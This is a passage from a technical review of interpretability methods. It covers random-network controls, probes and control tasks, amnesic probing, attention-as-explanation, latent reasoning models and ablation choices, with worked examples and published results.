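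A possible explanation is that some features follow a single token. Such a feature is easy to predict, but an untrained network can have one, because every token enters the network as its own list of numbers. In the largest model at step 0, one feature was active on the word "trainers", whether the word meant staff at a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. In the version with trained embeddings and random layers, another was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov.

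Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $i$, among the passages that activate it most. A feature active on only one token has entropy 0, and one spread evenly over four tokens has entropy 2. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones. In the random versions, entropy tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

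Entropy and the description score together separated the cases best. High entropy alone is not enough, since it was consistently high in the model with noise as its input, where features were active on unrelated words. In the random versions, the more tokens a feature was active on, the worse its description tended to fit. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

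Why would a random network have describable features at all? Heap and colleagues' first hypothesis is that text is already sparse, because most words and concepts are absent from any given passage. Let $z$ be a long list of possible features, nearly all of them zero for a given token, and let the matrix $D$ compress this list into an embedding $x = Dz$. A layer that multiplies by random weights $W$ then gives

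$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

This is still a combination of the same few features, so an autoencoder may be able to recover them. Real layers do more than multiply, but in small experiments the outputs of random two-layer networks still looked sparse, and sometimes sparser than the inputs. The sparser outputs support a second hypothesis, that random networks add some of this structure. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect dominates in Pythia.

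The paper concludes only that a high average description score does not prove that the features reflect learned computation. It does not claim that sparse autoencoders miss what trained models have learned. It presents entropy as a preliminary measure of how abstract a feature is, not a direct test. Its experiments cover one family of models and one main dataset, and it cites earlier work in which trained and random networks did differ, on one-layer language models and on models of chess games. A particular feature of a trained model may still reflect learned computation, but showing this requires evidence other than the average score.

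### Three probes against a hundred random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researcher repeats the analysis on $B$ randomised networks, whose results are called null results, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null results at least as good}}{B + 1}$$

The extra 1 counts the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be one more random draw, equally likely to have any rank among the $B + 1$ networks.

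With $B = 20$ random networks, a trained network that beats all of them gets $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network does as well as the trained one, $p$ rises to $2/21 \approx 0.095$, and the result is no longer significant. With $B = 100$, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/101 \approx 0.0099$, and $p$ stays below 0.05 even if four random networks match the trained one.

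Testing many layers raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. For 12 layers, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Even a layer that beats every random network can meet that threshold only if it is compared with at least 239 of them.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three findings from probes, using 100 randomised networks for each. Two of the experiments used BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanked-out words.

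To test for sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe on each layer to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. The probes did far better than guessing on every layer. But on no layer did they do significantly better than on the same layer of the randomised networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. A random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, so the average over a sentence reflects which words it contains, and a probe can learn which words are unfavourable. These probes are therefore not good evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment, though it may have.

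The second experiment tested whether probes could identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier researchers had found. The advantage over the randomised networks was much smaller, and it was significant only in the middle layers. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the comparison measures how much the trained layers add.

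In their third experiment, Méloux and colleagues used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they randomised only the layers after the embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and in the final layers their lead was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' results.

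The finding about places still holds when compared with random networks, as does the one about parts of speech in the middle layers. But a statistically significant difference can be small. If the random networks' results had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, a lead of five points would be 25 standard deviations. Most of the geographic information the probe could read was already in the embeddings before the first layer.

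### Different controls, different questions

In the place-name experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings because they wanted to know what the later layers contribute. If they had randomised the embeddings too, the trained model could have won merely because its embeddings contain geography. Each control preserves some properties of the trained network and destroys others, and this determines what a researcher can conclude when the trained network does better:

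| Control | What stays the same | What a better result in the trained network shows |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Training contributed to the pattern |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also what the model learned about each token | The later layers contributed |
| Labels shuffled for the analysis only | The trained network and its activations | The activations are related to the labels |
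| Network retrained on shuffled labels | Architecture, images and training procedure | The pattern depends on the true labels |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that step | Later training strengthened the pattern |
| Random rotation of the activations | Everything a linear probe can read | The pattern depends on the individual neurons |

The two controls with shuffled labels are easy to confuse. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled labels before training a network, which changed the network itself. A researcher who studies a finished network can instead shuffle the probe's training labels. This second control would not have revealed the problem with the sentiment result, because a random network's activations are related to sentiment, and a probe trained on the correct labels would beat one trained on shuffled labels. Researchers who work with probes also use control tasks,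 which give each word an arbitrary label.

A network with all its weights random can be either the model at step 0, before any training, or a trained model whose weights have been re-randomised. Heap and colleagues found that the re-randomised models often resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 models did. They suggest that this is because the size of the weights changes during training, and their randomisation preserved the trained sizes. A researcher who compares the trained model only with the step-0 model might therefore attribute a difference to learning when it comes from the scale of the weights.

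These controls take little computation on a trained network, except for retraining on shuffled labels. Méloux and colleagues note that several of them require no more computation than running the model once, and that researchers can reuse stored activations. They also consider the comparison with random networks an easy test to pass, partly because several incompatible explanations of a network may all pass it. Methods that intervene on a network have also produced apparent explanations of random networks, so the random-network control is relevant to them as well as to probes and pictures.

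Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows whether training produced a pattern, but not whether the network relies on it. A vestigial pattern, such as class selectivity in the early and middle layers of an image classifier, can therefore pass this test.

A pattern that appears in an untrained network can still be crucial, since the trained network may rely on something it had from the start. In the two-unit network, for example, unit $a$ would be just as crucial if random weights had produced it. Adebayo and colleagues similarly note that networks with random weights can represent images in useful ways, so an explanation that doesn't depend on the weights may still reveal something about the architecture.

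### One neuron, several datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), examined the same network on different datasets. Researchers often interpret a language model's neurons by looking at the inputs that activate them most. For neuron 221 in BERT, the top sentences from one dataset seemed to share a simple concept, but those from another dataset seemed to share a different one. A researcher with only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the first interpretation. The same thing happened with directions that combine many neurons, and randomly chosen directions looked as meaningful as individual neurons.

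Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that every common dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is $m + l$, where $m$ measures how much a sentence is about music and $l$ how much it is about law. The sentences that activate it most would all be about music in a collection of concert reviews, and all about law in a collection of court rulings. Each list would be accurate but would show only half of what the neuron responds to.

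The second reason is that BERT tends to give similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close to one another and alike in meaning, so a reader will find a theme in them even if the direction has no special role in the network. This explains why random directions looked meaningful, and why a coherent list of top sentences is weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept.

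Neuron 221 may still play an important role in BERT, but the experiment casts doubt on the function that a researcher would have attributed to it. Bolukbasi and colleagues say that such neurons encode something far more complex than the simple concept. A few directions did keep the same meaning in every dataset they tried, so some findings pass this control too.

Researchers can guard against the illusion by drawing their examples from varied sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes neurons that promote a particular next token and the attention heads that activate them. The texts that activated each neuron most came from at least two parts of the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. This makes a shared theme more convincing, but two sources are not many, and the paper notes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activations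 in only one kind of text. It also leaves weaker activations for future work. In the music-and-law example, a mixed collection would reveal both subjects only if each appeared among the top sentences. If the activation were $2m + l$, with $m$ and $l$ on the same scale, sentences about music could fill the whole list and hide the neuron's response to law.

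## Does the network use the information that can be read from it?

A network may not rely on a pattern even if the pattern comes from training and keeps its meaning across datasets, just as the output of the two-unit network does not depend on unit $b$. Researchers have encountered this difference between present and used information in work on probes, attention weights and, most recently, models that reason without writing their steps down.

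### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences through a finished network and records the activations $h$ for each word. The network's weights stay fixed. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score for every possible tag (noun, verb and so on) as a weighted sum of the activations,

$$s = Ah + c,$$

and chooses the tag with the highest score. Training adjusts only $A$ and $c$, and the researcher then measures accuracy on new sentences.

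High accuracy can mean that the activations represent parts of speech. But they may only identify the word, while the probe has memorised which words are nouns. To measure this memorising, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The gap over the control task is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results (in %) were:

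| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random tags, so its small advantage on real tags may come from memorising. Comparing layers by the gap between real-tag and random-tag accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer.

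Other researchers accept the need for a control but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. The real tag of "love" depends on the sentence, while its random tag never changes, so pure memorising is the best strategy only for the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags always reflects the probe's own capacity. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

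This dispute is about whether the accuracy comes from the probe or the network. Even a very large gap is no evidence that the network's later layers use the tags.

### Information the task did not require

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a case in which a network would not benefit from using a property. They trained networks to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. They trained a comparison network on an equally large sample of the ordinary data.

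They then probed both networks for tense, using sentences in which tense did vary. For one architecture, the probe was right 82.8% of the time on the past-tense network and 82.9% on the comparison network (guessing would give 50%). Probes for whether the subject or object was singular gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When networks of the same architecture started from random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random embeddings, the past-tense network and the network it was compared with scored about the same (63.1% and 63.8%).

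Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic task. Each example was a pair of strings of the letters a and b, and the network had to decide whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. In networks with fewer units, the probe did worse while accuracy on the main task held up, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant information.

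The experiment shows that a task doesn't necessarily need the information a probe can read from the network. It used small networks from before transformers became standard, so it doesn't show how often larger models carry unused information.

### Erasing a property

If a network uses a property, erasing it should change what the network does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a method. They train a linear probe and remove the directions it relies on from the activations. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the removal is

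$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Removing the part of $h = (3, 4)$ that lies along the probe's direction $w = (1, 0)$ leaves $h' = (0, 4)$. Researchers then train another probe on what remains, remove its directions, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common label.

Any such change may hurt performance, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives back the correct labels for the removed property and retrains the output layer to see whether performance recovers.

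They applied the method to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model predicted the right word. In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any erasure. All figures are percentages:

| Erased property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
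| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but erasing this information did not harm the network's performance. Probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure across the six properties, although only a very strong correlation would be detectable with so few cases. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method removed 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

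The finding about phrases holds for one layer and one kind of input. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. They also repeated the experiment with the word hidden from BERT, as in its training. Removing information about phrase starts then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when guessing a word from its context.

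### When erasure removes too much or too little

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that the method depends on the probe having found the right directions. Suppose a classifier's activations are $(m, p)$, where $m$ represents a person's profession and $p$ their gender. The classifier predicts profession from the sign of $m$ and ignores $p$. If profession and gender are correlated in the data, a probe for gender may use both numbers, with a slanted direction such as $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. Erasing that direction changes two people of the same profession as follows:

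| Activations before | $w \cdot h$ | Activations after | Predicted profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$ | 2.2 | $(-0.32, 0.24)$ | changes |
| $(1, -2)$ | −1.0 | $(1.6, -1.2)$ | stays the same |

Erasure has made a classifier that ignored gender depend on it. The classifier's accuracy falls, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had used gender before the erasure. Giving the labels back would not expose the mistake. The first number is now $0.64m - 0.48p$, so a retrained output layer that is given $p$ can recover $m$ exactly, which would seem to confirm the wrong conclusion. The random control may not expose the mistake either, because a few random directions in a large network will rarely hit the features the classifier uses.

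Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can learn such a slanted direction even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy. They then trained classifiers not to use a concept, by keeping it constant in the training data, and tested the erasure method on them. In one test, the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of words like "nobody" and "never". Whenever the concept was correlated with the task, repeated erasure eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Stopping early didn't solve this, because the first rounds of erasure could make a classifier more dependent on the concept.

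Erasure can also remove too little. *LEACE* (2023) repeated the part-of-speech experiment and found that after 20 rounds, which removed hundreds of dimensions, a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common label. The paper's own method, also called LEACE, changes the representations less and provably removes everything a linear probe could use. Erasing part-of-speech information with this method affected BERT's predictions mainly at layer 11, whereas probes read that information best from earlier layers.

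Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared the original method with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes just one direction per label, pointing from the average of all other words to the average of words with that label. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, their results for word prediction (in %, from 94.1 before erasure) were:

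| Method | After erasing parts of speech | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 71.0 | 94.0 |

In this repetition, the original method failed its control because random removal did more damage than removing part-of-speech information. The gentler methods passed. BERT's last layer seems to use parts of speech to predict words, but erasing that information lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points, not the 82 that Elazar and colleagues measured. Most of the loss was on function words such as determiners and conjunctions.

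The gentler methods don't fully solve the problem Kumar and colleagues raise. If profession and gender are correlated, the difference between the average activations for men and women also reflects profession, so mean projection would remove some information about both. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any erasure method on a classifier known not to use the concept, because the method should leave that classifier unchanged.

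### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights look like better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, because the network itself computes them and uses them to calculate its output. Many researchers took a large weight on a word to mean that the word had mattered to the decision.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights in networks that read a text and then combine the representations of its words in one attention layer. The weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered. They also shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, which they found easily.

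Different weights can lead to the same decision. Suppose the decision depends on $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the weight on word $i$ and $v_i$ is what that word contributes. If $v = (2, 2, -1)$, the weights $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$ both give 1.7. A reader would credit the first word or the second, depending on which set of weights they saw.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention weights by removing them. Their main networks classified reviews and questions by attending to sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the decision changed. Then they did the same for a randomly chosen weight. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. One reason is redundancy, since several sentences of a question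 about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

Serrano and Smith therefore also removed weights one after another until the decision changed. Removing the largest weights first took fewer removals than a random order, so the weights carried some information about importance. But an order based on gradients often took even fewer. In 10 of 16 networks, it changed the decision with fewer removals than the largest-first order for more than half the texts.

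In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's finding about correlations but criticised their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas a trained network computes the weights for every text with the same parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

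"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the networks needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On two collections of news articles, this lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper argued that attention can't explain the predictions of a network that doesn't need it, and left the news articles out of the remaining tests.

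Next, they gave the learned weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with equal weights, so the learned weights do reflect which words are informative. However, this is evidence about what the weights contain, and the first model may not depend on them in the same way.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test bears most directly on whether a network relies on its attention weights. They trained a complete network to make the same predictions as the original while keeping its attention as different as possible. This was harder than changing the attention for one text at a time, so Jain and Wallace had overstated how freely the weights can vary. But on film reviews, the new network still matched the original's F1 score, even though its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.405, out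 of a maximum of 0.693. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave attention weights from such networks to the simpler model, it usually did much worse than with the original weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a network's decision depends on what the explanation is for. A plausible explanation only has to make sense to people, while a faithful one has to reflect how the network reached its decision. They conceded that their results should make people cautious about treating attention weights as the only faithful explanation. The debate did not settle whether attention explains decisions in general, but after it a large weight on a word was no longer enough evidence that the network relied on that word.

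*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention to sentences to explain a legal classifier's predictions, but it also checks how the predictions change when the sentences with the most attention are removed. The 2019 experiments all concerned classifiers, most with only one or two attention layers, so the attention heads of transformers, including those whose attention follows grammatical relations, need to be tested separately.

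### Models that reason without words

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain of thought. Latent reasoning models replace some or all of these steps with hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each position. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains how this works in Coconut, a well-known method. Normally, a model turns its last hidden state into a word, which becomes its next input. Coconut uses the hidden state itself as the next input. After several such latent steps, the model writes its answer.

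Coconut trains a model in several stages, each replacing more of the written reasoning with latent steps. Another method, CODI, trains a model so that its hidden state just before the answer matches the one it has after reasoning in words.

Because nobody can read latent steps directly, researchers looked for patterns in them. Coconut's developers reported signs of breadth-first search, which explores several routes in parallel, one step at a time. Early hidden states seemed to hold several candidates, and later ones favoured those that led to the goal. Researchers could also decode intermediate results of a calculation from CODI's hidden states, and they concluded that the model used those states as a scratchpad. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) still states as background that Coconut's feedback enables a breadth-first search.

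Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested both claims. They trained versions of GPT-2 Small on two tasks, following links through a graph of categories (graph search) and solving school arithmetic problems. Besides Coconut and CODI, they studied four controls:

- a pause model, trained in the same stages as Coconut, but with learned filler tokens where Coconut feeds back its hidden states;
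- Coconut with an altered curriculum, which keeps the feedback but draws 30% of its training from other stages;
- GPT-2 trained to reason in words;
- GPT-2 without any training on the tasks.

To test the search claim, Aswal and colleagues interrupted each model after every latent step, had it continue from the word "Every", and computed the probability of each category it could reach at that depth. In Coconut, the probability of the correct categories rose with each step and the spread narrowed, as its developers had reported. The pause model showed the same pattern without any feedback. The model trained with the altered curriculum had feedback, but the pattern reversed and the probability fell with depth. The pattern therefore depended on how the model was trained and did not require feedback. Most of the probability was also on categories that led to the goal, so there was little sign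 of rival candidates.

To test the scratchpad claim, they passed each hidden state through the model's output layer to see which token it most resembled, and compared these tokens with the intermediate results in a written solution. The pause model produced more matches than CODI. Even the model trained to reason in words alternated, like CODI, between steps that decode to results and steps that don't. In every model, the later latent steps rarely matched the corresponding written steps, though they should if the model kept an ordered scratchpad.

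Like a pattern in an untrained network, one that reappears in a control can still be crucial. The pause model solves the graph task nearly as well as Coconut, and it may be searching or calculating at its filler tokens too. To find out whether the latent steps matter, Aswal and colleagues removed them and measured accuracy (in %):

| Model, based on GPT-2 | Graph search | Latent steps removed | Arithmetic | Latent steps removed |
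|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause model | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On graph search, Coconut displayed the search pattern but did not need the latent states that contained it. On arithmetic, it lost most of its accuracy without its latent states. The model trained on the altered curriculum even did better at arithmetic once its latent steps were removed. It may have fallen back on writing the steps out, because its training kept mixing in earlier stages with written reasoning. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the model trained to reason in words.

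Attention was no better a guide than the decoded patterns to what the network used. On graph search, the pause model attended heavily to its filler tokens just before answering, but removing them made no difference. Even GPT-2 with no task training attended to latent positions that the researchers had forced on it.

### Degrees of use

Removal shows whether a model can manage without its latent steps, which is a different question from whether they affect the answer when they are present. Aswal and colleagues therefore also patched activations, at chosen positions, from a first run on one question into a second run on a question with a different answer. They scored the result as

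$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those of the first run. If the second question moves the output by 2 units and patching reduces the difference to 0.5, recovery is 0.75.

On graph search, restoring the latent steps recovered nothing, but restoring the question's positions recovered a lot. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent steps together had a strong effect in both versions of Coconut and in CODI, even though the rest of the input came from the wrong question.

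They also looked for directions in the latent steps to which the model's loss was most sensitive. If the columns of $B$ are these directions, the change they made was

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,BB^{\top}h$$

so $\alpha = 0$ erases that part of the hidden state and $\alpha = 10$ makes it ten times as large. On arithmetic, erasing the sensitive directions lowered accuracy in every model, while erasing as many random ones did nothing. On graph search, erasing them did no harm, but amplifying them strongly in Coconut and the pause model changed far more answers than amplifying random directions did.

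Aswal and colleagues conclude from this that use is a matter of degree, and that earlier researchers were wrong to ask only whether a model uses its latent steps or bypasses them. The evidence is good for arithmetic but weaker for graph search, where it depends largely on amplification by factors of up to 100. A direction that can change an answer when amplified that much may have almost no effect at its normal size, and Aswal and colleagues warn that such interventions can push a model into unfamiliar states.

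The same experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model, show that reliance on the latent steps also varies with the underlying model. Removing the steps again made no difference on graph search. On arithmetic, it lowered Coconut's accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1% and the pause model's from 26.8% to 3.9%, far larger drops than with GPT-2. CODI's accuracy fell from 44.6% to 23.5%, even though the Llama version no longer showed the scratchpad-like alternation. A model can therefore depend on its latent steps without showing the pattern that was supposed to explain how it uses them.

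The tests sometimes gave conflicting results. In the Llama version of Coconut, restoring the latent steps recovered almost nothing on arithmetic, although removing them lowered the score by 21 points. Aswal and colleagues also noticed that in GPT-2, latent steps with little influence hardly changed from one to the next, while influential ones kept changing. This pattern did not hold in Llama, where Coconut's latent steps on arithmetic hardly changed. All these models are small by current standards, take only about six latent steps, and were trained on one task at a time.

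*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (October 2026) tests whether a model's answer follows the content of its latent steps. It gives the model the reasoning from a twin question and checks whether the model then gives the twin's answer. With written reasoning, the model did so for 97% of pairs. With latent steps, the rate was 32% for CODI, 7% for Coconut, and at most 40% for the paper's own method. These results are compatible with Coconut's large loss on arithmetic, because a model may not read the answer from its latent steps but still need them to answer well, for example as room for calculation.

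Aswal and colleagues analysed only finished models. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) follows latent reasoning models based on GPT-2 through training and scores how much their answers change when their reasoning is altered. At the best checkpoints, the score was 0.725 for written reasoning, 0.166 for Coconut and 0.038 for CODI. CODI's score was low throughout training. Coconut's was much higher at first, but it fell by 42.3 percentage points during the second and third stages of training while accuracy rose.

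## What does removing a component show?

Removing a component shows whether a behaviour survives without it, but not whether the network normally relies on it. The behaviour may survive the loss of a crucial component because other components make up for it. It may also disappear when an incidental component is removed, because the removal can do damage that has little to do with the component's function.

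### What to put in a component's place

To ablate a component of a network, researchers overwrite its activations with other values, let the later layers compute as usual, and measure how much the network's behaviour changes. They have to substitute values because the later layers still need input from the component.

Many of the experiments use a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". They measured the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a difference of $d$ makes the first name $e^d$ times as likely as the second. GPT-2 Small's average difference was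 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

The simplest replacement value is zero, but zero is arbitrary. Suppose a component outputs about 10 on every input, and a later unit subtracts 10 to compensate. Setting the component to zero (zero ablation) shifts the later unit's result by 10, even though the component carried no information about the input. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps for this reason, and used each component's average activation instead.

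Replacing the activation with its average solves the problem in this example, but the average may be a value that never occurs. For instance, a component that outputs 0 and 20 equally often has an average of 10. A third option, resampling, inserts the activation from another input. This value is realistic, but it doesn't match the current input, and the result varies with the input drawn.

When a component's output is replaced with its average, the information removed depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name a head was passing on, but kept the fact that it was passing on a name. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept useful information, such as the fact that one name occurs twice.

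*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with whichever constant gives the model the lowest loss. A constant carries no information about the input, so if another method does more damage, the extra damage can't come from lost information. The paper calls the cause of this extra damage "spoofing", because the inserted value acts as a false signal to the rest of the network. In the first example, the best constant is 10, and all the damage from zero ablation comes from spoofing.

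Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for how strong such a false signal is. They study pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, then replacing $a$ with the value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

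A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. If a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero on the true statement gives $\lambda = 2(2-0)/(1-3) = -2$, so it signals "false" more strongly than it did on the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives $\lambda = 2$, which exaggerates the correct signal. Zero ablation therefore makes this neuron signal "false" for both statements instead of silencing it.

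*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices researchers make when removing part of a model. They include which replacement value to use, whether to remove whole components or only the connections between them, and whether to do so at every position in the text or only at some. No two of the published studies the paper compares make all the same choices, so their results are hard to compare directly.

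As in the experiments that erased a property, the researcher also needs a control, usually removing the same number of random components of the same size. If removing three chosen attention heads lowers accuracy by 10 points and removing three random heads lowers it by 9, the researcher has learned little about the chosen heads. The random heads should also come from similar layers, because removing heads from early layers may do more or less damage than removing them from late layers.

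### An output that is A or B

Removal can miss components that matter. Let the input $x$ be 0 or 1, let two components A and B both copy it, and let the output be 1 if A or B is 1:

| Input | Intervention | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 |
| 1 | set A to 0 | 1 |
| 1 | set B to 0 | 1 |
| 1 | set both to 0 | 0 |
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 | set A to 1 | 1 |
| 0 | set B to 1 | 1 |

As in the earlier toy network with redundant units, removing A or B alone makes each look incidental. But in a search for a circuit, {A} looks complete because the output still equals the input when only A is left, and {B} looks complete for the same reason.

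The last two rows show a test that avoids this problem. Starting from the input 0, forcing either component to 1 changes the output, so the test reveals both. But it would miss both if the output were 1 only when A and B are both 1, because forcing either one alone would change nothing. In that case, removing either component would reveal it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that most automatic searches for circuits rely on removing components. Suppose either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the output. If a search removes A first, the output doesn't change, so the search discards A. Removing B then destroys the output, so the search keeps B and returns {B}. If it had tried B first, it would have returned {A}.

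Chen and colleagues therefore combined two searches in GPT-2 Small. In the first, they ran the model on a normal sentence and replaced activations with those from an altered one, in which, for example, "Alice" rather than "John" gave the drink. In the second, they ran the model on the altered sentence and restored activations from the normal one. If only the second search found a connection, they classified it as part of an "or" gate. As expected, removing one connection from such a gate had little effect. On the indirect-object task, these gates almost always joined components with the same function.

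The combined search also gave more consistent results. For circuits of 500 connections, it reduced the average number of connections that differed between two runs by about 2 to 45, depending on the search method. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the new circuits reproduced the model's output no better than the old ones. This is consistent with the example, where {A} already reproduces the output perfectly.

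### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy by accident. Their circuit for the indirect-object task has 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend from the end of the sentence back to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Before the removal, only four of the eight closely resembled the name movers.

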